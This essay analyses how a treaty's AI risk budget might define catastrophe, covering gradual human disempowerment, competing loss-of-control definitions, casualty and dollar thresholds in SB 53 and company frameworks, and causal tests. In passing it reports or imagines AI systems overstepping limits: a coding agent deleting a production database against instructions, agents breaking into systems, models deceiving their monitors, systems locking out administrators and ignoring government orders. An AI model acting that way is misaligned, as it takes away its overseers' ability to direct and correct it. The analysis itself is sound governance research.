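Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the damage it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and consume content could keep such an ideology going without many human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example, which did little harm, of an idea that spreads easily through machines. In 2023 a volatile personality that called itself Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts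 ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce the same personality in other companies' models.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil or similar sources, rulers depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI profits could put every government in that position. Automated forces might not refuse orders as human police can, and AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they start. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain what they mean.

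Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, culture and the state could make each other worse rather than keep each other in check. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people avoid poverty but come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying for more automation. No person or AI system has to plan any of this. Kulveit and colleagues expect the eventual loss of human influence to be "effectively irreversible", and think it could even end in extinction, because keeping humans alive takes a lot of resources.

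The case rests on plausible mechanisms and historical analogies. Oil states are decent evidence that governments become less responsive when they need citizens less. But their rulers still need human soldiers and officials, so we can't infer from oil states how far the effect would go if rulers needed neither. By the paper's figures, labour's share of the American economy was still stable.

### A catastrophe without a date

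Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive path to catastrophe from an accumulative one. On the decisive path, an extremely capable AI system causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster, which fits Ord's view of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". On the accumulative path, many smaller harms wear down society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, whose total effect is significant even though each one seems minor.

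Her accumulative path still ends in a collapse, which can be dated at least roughly, so a budget could cover it. Most of the damage, though, might build up before the period in which the collapse happens. Gradual disempowerment is harder to cover because it need not involve a collapse. Courts, companies and parliaments could keep working smoothly while people's influence over them shrinks towards zero.

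Kasirzadeh draws both paths as curves that rise to a threshold, one steeply and one slowly, but she leaves the value of the threshold to other work. Kulveit and colleagues also list the critical "thresholds or tipping points" among their open research questions. A risk budget has to specify the threshold. Suppose AI systems make 5% of the world's major economic decisions today and their share rises by three percentage points a year. No single year looks like a catastrophe. The target event happens in year 15 if the treaty sets the threshold at 50%, and in year 29 if it sets it at 90%. In this scenario, the event is certain to happen during a 20-year budget under the first threshold and certain not to under the second, whatever probability the parties agreed on.

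Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular content that people create, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. But such figures don't distinguish a loss of human influence from useful help. A minister who takes good advice from an AI system may deliver more of what voters want, yet by these measures, power would have shifted to the AI system.

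Existing safety tests don't fill the gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) analyses sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Of the two, it lists only the sudden kind among the risks that motivate the capability tests frontier developers typically run.

### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people will still own capital when their labour is worthless. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them. On this account, a few people become extremely rich, but humanity as a whole keeps its wealth.

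One answer is that owning something is different from controlling it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, points to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created. Kings began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These examples are a fair warning against relying on legal titles, but English kings lost their power to other humans, much of it through civil war and revolution, which people could hardly fail to notice.

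Another objection in the notes is that it is unclear how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were honest and did what they wanted. These people would see the danger coming and would be few enough to make a deal. The notes therefore put the disempowerment of all humans despite well-behaved AI at about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend), though that ratio is a guess. Leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that gives them wealth and power for life and leaves AI systems in charge afterwards, particularly if those who refuse fall behind. Still, the objection seems to weaken the claim that everyone would lose power more than the claim that most people would.

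Handing over decisions might also be good, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and AI systems that shared their goals might govern better. If so, a definition based on who makes the decisions would count a success as a catastrophe. A better test would be whether people could take the decisions back. A participant in the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility, meaning roughly that an AI system accepts correction from people, would solve the problem. It would help, but somebody has to decide whose corrections the system should accept. If it accepts every correction from a ministry or a company, the public may still have no influence over it.

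A slow process also gives people time to respond, and the notes suggest leaving most of the work until the problem is better understood. This is reasonable if people remain able to respond, but *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which delegating gradually erodes the abilities people would need to resist.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh leave out too much of society. In their scenarios, he argues, feedback only makes the danger worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects political movements, differences between countries and sudden reversals. Fear of AI might even cause upheaval before the technology does, as a rumour can destroy a sound bank when its customers rush to withdraw their money.

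Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect companies to lobby against it and AI-equipped states to suppress it. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, though not enough to say how likely one is. If he is right, a monitoring body would have more to observe, because uprisings and reversals happen on identifiable dates, unlike quiet delegation.

### Loss of control by degrees

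Most official texts refer to loss of control instead of disempowerment. Loss of control concerns people's control over an AI system, while disempowerment concerns their control over the future. People can be disempowered without a loss of control, because AI systems used in a coup may obey the plotters perfectly, and every system involved in a gradual transfer of power may do what its operator asks.

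*The Missing Boundary* (2026) sets the lowest threshold for loss of control. It covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own. Loss of control occurs if an agent takes an action that its operator hasn't authorised, the action changes something outside the agent, and no safeguard stops the change. Intentions and blocked attempts don't count. Investigators can check each condition from records and date every event.

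*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares how policy documents define loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". An American bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal includes a system that merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators.

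An example from Stix and colleagues shows how these definitions differ. A coding system deleted a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the Code covers this case because people couldn't reliably direct the system, but the International AI Safety Report's definition excludes it because regaining control was easy. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, since the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant effect on the EU market.

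They propose their own three degrees of loss of control. Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, based on an American government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation.

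| Definition | Operative test | Must the loss be hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| *The Missing Boundary* | An unauthorised action has an external effect | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "operates beyond the scope intended" | No |
| EU Code of Practice | People can't "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model | No |
| International AI Safety Report | "no clear path to regaining control" | Yes |
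| Bounded, in Stix and colleagues | Great damage that people can eventually contain | Yes, but not impossible |
| Strict, in Stix and colleagues | Maximum harm that nobody can ever contain | Yes, impossible |

To develop these categories, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for a damage estimate. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four ended in extinction. They plotted severity against persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but used the same dollar estimate for both. The graph therefore can't distinguish a week-long disaster from one that lasts decades if both cost the same. They also excluded human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". If the economy grew, a permanent loss of human influence might not register as damage.

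They acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", where nobody can say when it happened. Their strict category avoids this difficulty mainly because all its concrete cases are extinctions.

### Substitutes for "permanent"

Since people living under a takeover can't tell whether it will last, a treaty needs something observable in place of permanence. The simplest option is to count any loss that people are unable to reverse for N years. Every permanent loss lasts at least that long, so for losses that begin within the budget period,

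P(permanent loss) ≤ P(loss lasting at least N years)

A 1% limit on losses of at least N years therefore also keeps the probability of permanent loss at or below 1%. This is an advantage because the parties can apply the rule without predicting the distant future.

However, the rule also counts some temporary losses as permanent. Suppose people living under an AI-backed regime have a 5% chance each year of regaining control. About 60% of such regimes would last ten years, 28% would last 25 years and 8% would last fifty. A longer test excludes more of the temporary regimes but takes longer to give a result. If a takeover happened in 2035, a 25-year test couldn't confirm it until 2060. Forecasters would have to estimate the probability in advance anyway, but the result would come too late to help them improve their estimates.

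The treaty must also define being unable to reverse something, because people who are content with AI government may never try. In a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* by GideonF (2025), Davidmanheim complains that writers on disempowerment leave control undefined. He suggests, as an extreme version, that humanity has control if whatever it unanimously chose would happen. He notes that a simple majority would not work as a test, because even now a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably have a particular data centre switched off.

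A workable test might lie between these. For example, a government could order its ministries to run an essential service without AI for a month, and inspectors could check whether they managed it. Repeating the test every few years would help date the stages of a gradual process. However, the test would reveal lost skills better than lost willingness, and a government that had given up real power might stop ordering it.

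The other substitute is expert judgement. A panel could declare a loss irreversible if, say, it put the chance of recovery within fifty years below 5%. It could answer within months and consider details that a fixed period ignores, such as who commands the police. But the panel could easily be wrong. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues discuss, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, with no clear way to recover. People eventually take the systems offline and slowly recover, but a panel that met in the first week might have declared the loss permanent.

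Experts would also need protection from the new rulers after a successful coup, who would choose the panel or abolish it. Expert judgement therefore seems more useful for estimating the risk beforehand and for monitoring a slow transfer of power, while a fixed period is better for deciding afterwards whether the event occurred.

### One scenario under the competing definitions

Suppose that between 2030 and 2045 most governments hand tax collection, budgeting and policing to AI systems. Incomes rise and nobody dies as a result. In 2046 newly elected governments order the systems to return the work to human officials. The systems keep doing the work, and too few people know how to do it for governments to switch the systems off safely. Governments rebuild their civil services and regain control in 2058.

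| Definition | Does the event happen? |
|---|---|
| *The Missing Boundary* | Yes, in 2046, when the systems first act against orders |
| EU Code of Practice, read literally | Yes, by 2046, and earlier if the ability had already gone |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, if officials see no clear way back in 2046 |
| Stix and colleagues | Bounded, assuming damage above $1.4 billion, but not strict |
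| Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe | No, because no irreversible collapse follows |
| Loss lasting at least 10 years | Yes, confirmed in 2056 |
| Loss lasting at least 25 years | No |
| Expert panel in 2047 | Probably yes, and wrongly |
| Permanent loss, judged by the actual result | No |

If the budget period ended in 2050, the result of the ten-year test would depend on whether the treaty dated the event to the start of the loss or to its tenth anniversary. The table also barely covers 2030 to 2045, when governments gave the power away. Kulveit and colleagues would probably call those years relative disempowerment, but without regular tests nobody would find out how far it had gone until the orders failed.

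Now suppose the directors of the company that built the systems had secretly been able to command them all along. Someone always controlled the systems, so the International AI Safety Report's definition no longer applies. If the company counts as the operator, the definition in *The Missing Boundary* doesn't apply either, because the systems did only what their operator authorised. The elected governments have lost just as much power as in the previous case, but a budget that limited only loss of control would not count it.

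## Where are the numerical lines for mass harm drawn?

Legislators, companies and researchers have set many numerical thresholds for deaths and financial losses, but there is no agreed number for lost human influence. The lowest thresholds are just above 50 people killed or injured. The highest is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people.

### From fifty people to a tenth of humanity

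The lowest lines are in the laws of three American states. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's most advanced models will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word.

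An earlier draft of SB 53, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set the casualty line at more than 100 people. New York's original bill covered harm to 100 or more, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Both states later halved the casualty figure but kept the $1 billion figure. None of the sixteen findings at the start of SB 53 gives a reason for either number.

The three states' agreement is weak evidence that the line is in the right place, because they did not write their acts independently. New York amended its act to bring it closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), and Illinois based much of its act on the other two (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The governor of New York signed the final version of that state's act in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027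 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), as does the Illinois act.

OpenAI uses two lines at once. Its own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it set this line high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, sets the line at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. The higher line may change. OpenAI still relied on the *Preparedness Framework* in September 2026, when it classified its Astra model in *Path to Astra*, but Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming.

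Few other companies give a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies it covered below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, partly because they often use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe. A draft from xAI in February 2025 used more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind and Meta described severe outcomes in their 2025 frameworks without counting deaths. A company's own definition matters less in California, where any company with over $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk as the state defines it.

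The EU's Code of Practice sets no numerical threshold for deaths or financial losses. It lists four risks to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The test in the underlying law is whether the effect on the EU market is significant.

Researchers who study global catastrophes use much higher figures. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would count as a global catastrophe, while 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not. They left the range in between open. A 2016 report with the same title, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, set the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population. The COVID toll that Russell gave is well over 10 million but only a fortieth of the 2016 threshold. The Second World War wouldn't have met that threshold either, because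 it killed about 3 or 4% of the world's population.

MIT FutureTech, a research group that surveyed experts about AI harms up to 2030, set its threshold between those in the laws and those in these definitions. Its worst level, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. It also includes a global democratic collapse, a total surveillance state and the complete abolition of rights, so an event can reach this level without killing anyone.

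| Definition | People | Money | Other conditions or triggers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage | Single incident, listed conduct | Company safety plans and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same | Same, with faster reporting |
| Illinois's act | Same | Same | Same | Same, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 |
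| OpenAI, governance framework | Over 50 killed | $1 billion in property losses | Single incident | Compliance with state and EU rules |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | New kind of harm, immediate or impossible to remedy | Choosing which AI abilities to track |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Significant effect on the EU market | Compliance with the EU's AI Act |
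| MIT FutureTech | Over 1 million killed | $100 billion and up | Democratic collapse, total surveillance and others | Expert survey |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million killed | $10 trillion | None | Research |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | A tenth of humanity killed | No figure | Comparable harm also counts | Research |

### What the state laws count

The state laws count deaths and serious injuries equally, so 51 serious injuries are enough even if nobody dies. This matters a lot for chemical attacks, which often injure far more people than they kill. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people and severely injured about fifty more. Such an attack would just pass the line in the state laws but fall far short of the 50 deaths in OpenAI's governance framework. None of the three acts defines a serious injury, so a court might have to decide whether lasting psychological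 harm counts.

The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

This list leaves out some deadly cases. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital network, checks and approves every step, and 60 patients die. On a plain reading of SB 53, the attack doesn't qualify because a human oversaw it, though it would if the model had carried it out on its own. A conventional bomb that someone builds with a model's advice doesn't qualify either, however many people it kills. A budget meant to cover mass-casualty misuse would need a longer list or none at all.

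The laws then exclude harm from information that people can easily find elsewhere, harm from a combination of software to which the model didn't materially contribute, and harm from lawful activity of the federal government. The last exclusion may be sensible in a state law, since a state has little power over the army. In a treaty, every government would probably want the same exemption for itself, and a war fought with AI weapons could then kill millions without counting against the risk budget.

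Property includes intangible property, such as data, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If an AI agent does $50 million of damage to a bank's systems and the bank's shares then lose $5 billion in value, the property loss is still $50 million. It is less clear whether income the bank loses while its systems are down counts as a loss of property. The earlier draft of SB 53 referred to "damage to rights in money or property", which might have settled the question, but the final text doesn't mention money.

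Companies must also report much smaller events. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that injures one person. It also includes a model using deception to subvert its developer's monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Companies have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A risk budget could use the reported incidents as proxy events, although the public will see the reports only in anonymised summaries.

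### One incident or four hundred?

All three state laws require the harm to come from a single incident. Suppose an AI agent, acting without human oversight, attacks 400 hospitals over a year. Each attack seriously harms two patients and does $6 million of damage. The campaign harms 800 people and costs $2.4 billion, which is 16 times the casualty line and more than twice the money line. But if each attack counts as a separate incident, none comes close to either line.

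Someone could argue that the whole campaign is one incident, because one agent carried it out for one purpose. The laws don't define "incident", so a court would have to decide. In a similar dispute after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court, with billions of dollars at stake, over whether the two plane crashes counted as one occurrence or two.

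According to the Harvard Gazette, out-of-control AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into hundreds of American and Australian systems in 2026, including some government systems. The laws' list of conduct includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from control. If such breaches ever did serious damage, whether it passed $1 billion could depend on whether the damage from each breach was added together.

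A budget could instead count all the harm that one model contributes to in a year. That would include the hospital campaign, but it might include too much else. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024. If a popular model contributed to 7% of losses on that scale, it would pass the $1 billion line every year through ordinary fraud, and the probability of the target event would be close to 100%. A better rule might add up attacks within a fixed period that share an attacker or exploit the same flaw. Investigators would then have to identify who was behind each attack, which is often difficult in cybercrime.

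Slow harms also fall outside a single-incident rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar limit, because OpenAI only fully tracks a category of AI ability if its harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be impossible with the tools available in 2021, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability that could cause it. These criteria are reasonable for deciding what to test before releasing a model, but as a definition of catastrophe they would omit most of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

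### The price of a casualty

If a definition counts an event as a catastrophe when it causes either a set number of deaths or a set amount of financial damage, it treats the two as equally serious. Dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied exchange rate. Presumably nobody who chose these figures meant to put a price on a life, but the rate shows which threshold is easier to reach.

| Definition | Casualties | Money | Implied rate |
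|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, taking 2,000 people and $200 billion | Killed or gravely injured | Economic damage | $100 million |
| The three state laws | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| The earlier California and New York bills | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million killed | $10 trillion | $1 million |
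| MIT FutureTech's catastrophic level | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The highest rate is a thousand times the lowest. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation used about $13 million per death in 2023 when deciding whether safety measures were worth their cost. The state laws' rate is a little higher than that, even though it counts injuries as well as deaths. MIT FutureTech's rate is over a hundred times lower.

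MIT FutureTech's scale also implies different dollar values per death at different levels. The "substantial" level starts at one death or $1 million, and "severe" starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so both imply about $1 million per death. The top level, "catastrophic," starts at about 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies about $100,000 per death. The scale also has a gap between $10 billion, where "severe" losses stop, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" ones start, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no level to put it in.

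A low exchange rate of dollars per death makes it likely that an event will qualify on cost alone. By Russell's figures, Chernobyl cost about $1 trillion and killed 4,000 people, which is $250 million per death. That is ten times MIT FutureTech's line for financial damage but only 0.4% of its line for deaths. The experts were told to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a second Chernobyl would count as catastrophic. COVID, which cost about $800,000 per death by the same source, would pass both lines. The ratio of financial damage to deaths varies so much between disasters that no single exchange rate could make the two lines equally hard to reach.

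A high rate doesn't solve the problem if expensive events are more common than deadly ones. American officials estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that disabled companies' computers around the world, did about $10 billion in damage, ten times the money line in the state laws. As far as anyone knows, the attack killed or seriously injured far fewer than 50 people. AI systems are already good at cyberattacks, whereas nobody has yet used one in a biological attack that killed large numbers of people.

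For a target event with both triggers, the probability splits into two parts:

P(E) = P(over 50 casualties) + P(over $1 billion, but no more than 50 casualties)

Suppose the risk from mass-casualty events is 5% over a decade and the risk from purely financial events is 35%, for a total of 40%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Preventing every mass-casualty event would lower the total only to 35%. Preventing a seventh of the purely financial events would lower it just as much and would probably be much easier, since banks and software companies already spend heavily on preventing them. A government could then meet its share of the budget by improving bank security while the risk of an engineered pandemic stayed the same.

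Separate limits for casualties and money seem better than dropping money from the definition, though either would avoid this. Some financial losses are catastrophic in themselves, and a collapse of the banking system could cause deaths that nobody could trace to a particular incident. The parties would have to negotiate two numbers, but changes in one kind of harm could not mask changes in the other.

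### The Belfer Center's definition

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" on a major AI-enabled terror event, imagining that the attack had happened and asking how. Their definition, which Casper gave in the Harvard Gazette interview, uses the casualty and monetary figures from the state laws.

But it doesn't cover the same events. It requires terrorism, which the laws don't mention, and it doesn't list the conduct that counts. If the criminal who attacked the hospital network were a terrorist, the attack would be a major terror event for the Belfer Center but not a catastrophic risk in California, because a human approved every step. If an agent did the same thing on its own, with no terrorist involved, it would be a catastrophic risk in California but not a major terror event for the Belfer Center. Casper also refers to damages in general, which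 could include the lost share value that the laws exclude. The Belfer Center's estimate of terrorism risk therefore covers different events from a budget based on SB 53.

Borrowing the legal line still makes sense for a study of terrorism. It lets researchers and regulators compare their work, and 50 casualties is low enough that governments might see an event cross the line and learn from it. Casper expects them to. He considers the risks credible within months or a year or two, if not already, and believes that "something's eventually going to happen". He says risk management aims to make very bad incidents less frequent and easier to endure. If he is right, the chance of at least one event at this line over a few decades is close to 100% whatever the parties do, so a limit on how often such events happen would be more useful than a limit on the chance that any happen at all.

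### From company duties to a global goal

State legislators chose the line for laws that regulate how companies manage and report risk. SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety plan and follow it, summarise its risk assessments and report incidents, with a fine of up to $1 million if it doesn't. The law doesn't forbid the company to train or release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. New York's maximum fine is $3 million for repeat violations. A low line is reasonable when the consequences are this mild, because a false alarm means some paperwork for a company, while a missed danger could kill many people. If a limit forced governments to halt AI development, false alarms would do far more damage, and the parties would have good reason to want a higher line.

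The laws also set no probability threshold. A risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the laws don't specify whether a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million is material. A company can comply with the laws without estimating a probability. The parties to a budget could copy the severity threshold from the laws, but would have to work out the rest themselves.

A global goal has to cover everyone's models, whereas a company's duties cover only its own. The state laws apply to developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and only the larger developers have to publish safety plans. A terrorist could use an open-weight model trained with less computation than that. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another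 law.

Inflation slowly lowers the real value of a dollar threshold too. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion will be worth half as much in about 23 years. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. Stix and colleagues adjusted their $1.4 billion threshold for inflation, and a treaty meant to last for decades would need the same adjustment. A threshold of a tenth of humanity wouldn't, because it changes with the world's population.

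The main argument for adopting the statutory line anyway is that it exists. Large AI companies already have to work with it, and one of them has written it into its own compliance policy. If the parties dropped the single-incident rule and the list of conduct, a limit on events with more than 50 casualties would also cap the risk of everything worse, because

P(extinction) ≤ P(more than 50 casualties)

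But the cap would be far too loose for extinction. A 5% limit on attacks with more than 50 casualties might be ambitious, yet it would still allow up to a 5% chance of extinction. To guarantee Russell's extinction limit of one in 100 million through this line alone, the parties would have to keep the chance of any AI incident with more than 50 casualties below one in 100 million, which no government could promise.

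## When does a catastrophe count as caused by AI?

An event should count against an AI risk budget only if AI caused it, so the parties need a causal test as well as a severity threshold. There are at least five candidates, roughly from the strictest to the loosest:

- AI was the direct agent. An AI system did the harmful thing itself, without a human directing it.
- AI was necessary. The event would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test.
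- AI contributed materially. It was a significant cause, even if the event might have happened anyway.
- AI raised the probability. The event was more likely than it would have been without AI.
- The event happened during rapid change that AI produced.

### The wording in laws and company policies

The laws in California and New York use a material-contribution test. California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, doesn't define "materially contribute", but the three kinds of conduct it lists narrow the phrase considerably. Two of them, escape from control and unsupervised attacks or crimes, come close to a direct-agent test. Only the third, expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, allows for a human to be mainly responsible.

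The first version of New York's act was more specific about harm that somebody else does with a company's model. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, the company's activities had to be "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm", and the other person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them. This standard is hard to meet for rare disasters. If a company sees a 2% chance that somebody will use its model to start a pandemic, the pandemic is foreseeable but improbable. The amended act uses California's wording instead, though under the New York State Senate's text companies can still argue that another person or factor was responsible.

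Meta's February 2025 framework uses a but-for test, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" (quoted in Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is necessary for a catastrophe, because a terrorist could use the other one. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause his cancer. He would still have developed cancer if he had avoided any one of the mines, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mining company liable.

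Under a shared budget, investigators can avoid this problem by applying the but-for test to AI as a whole and considering whether the disaster would have happened if nobody had released such models.

### Three catastrophes under each test

Suppose three catastrophes are all severe enough to pass the threshold. In the first, trained biologists engineer a pandemic after months of asking a chatbot how to fix failed experiments. In the second, humans make every decision, but a government bombs a rival's data centres because it fears the rival is about to build superintelligent AI, and this leads to nuclear war. In the third, autonomous agents break into the control systems of a national power grid without being told to, and the grid collapses for weeks.

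| Test | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war over an AI race | Grid collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agent | No | No | Yes |
| Necessary: AI as a whole | Only if the biologists would have failed without it | Yes, unless the states would have fought anyway | Yes, unless the grid would have failed anyway |
| Necessary: one particular model | No, if another chatbot would have done | No | Yes, unless agents running on another model would have done the same |
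| Material contribution | Yes, if the chatbot's help was substantial | Yes, if the race to build AI counts as "AI" | Yes |
| State laws | Yes, if the help was expert-level | No, because no model did anything on the list | Yes |
| Raised probability | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| During rapid change | Yes, if AI was changing society quickly at the time | Same | Same |

The direct-agent test is simple, but it leaves out a pandemic created by biologists with AI's help, which may be the AI disaster that governments worry about most in the near term. The but-for test could include it, but investigators might never be able to work out whether the biologists would have succeeded without AI. The material-contribution test is easier to apply, at least if the chat logs survive.

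Asking whether AI raised the probability of a catastrophe works better for forecasts than for classifying an event afterwards. A forecaster can estimate the probability with and without AI, but after a single pandemic, nobody can observe how likely it was. Doctors have a similar problem with smoking. They know that it causes most lung cancer, but they often can't tell whether a particular patient would have become ill anyway. A treaty might therefore need to use raised probability for its risk estimates and material contribution to decide whether a catastrophe caused by AI has happened.

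A nuclear war that humans start over AI is the hardest case. *CENTRY* defines AI risk as expected harm "resulting from an AI system's behavior", which excludes such a war. This makes sense for a method that monitors one organisation's system, since no safeguard on the system would have prevented the war. But a treaty that slowed the AI race might have, so governments could reasonably want the budget to include such wars.

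Read literally, the rapid-change test would count a volcanic eruption in the same decade as the change. If the parties add that the change must have made the event more likely, the test becomes the raised-probability test. People who worry that AI could overwhelm institutions in general would lose little by accepting that test, because it doesn't require anyone to identify a particular AI system as the cause.

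These choices greatly affect how much of the estimated risk a budget covers. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 contest essay, assumes that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5.7% from loss of control and 6.0% from other AGI-related causes, including nuclear wars and pandemics that AI makes worse. A budget for loss of control alone would miss about half of this risk. If the total also includes recoverable global catastrophes, that budget would miss 16.9 of 26 percentage points.

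These figures are rough. The essay takes its total from a forecasting site and uses judgement to split it up. The site's question was about catastrophes due to an AI "failure-mode", and some forecasters may not have counted a war that AI merely made more likely.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to a baseline:

marginal risk = P(E with AI) − P(E in the baseline)

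If the chance of an engineered pandemic over a decade is 1% without AI and 3% with it, the marginal risk is two percentage points. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new dangers, such as rogue AI. They would express the increase in percentage points instead of as a proportion, because a 5% rise adds far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

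*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same division. It first estimates the risk of each scenario without large language models, based on historical rates and case studies, and then estimates the risk with them. Loss of control has no such baseline, so all of its risk counts as AI risk.

For misuse, people disagree about what belongs in the baseline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests the risks that society already accepts from earlier technologies, such as search engines. Tests of whether a model helps people make weapons often use a similar baseline, comparing its answers with what people can find online. SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information works in a similar way, but the information must be available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a company can't excuse its chatbot by pointing to a rival's. (If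 people post enough chatbot answers on ordinary websites, that distinction may wear away.)

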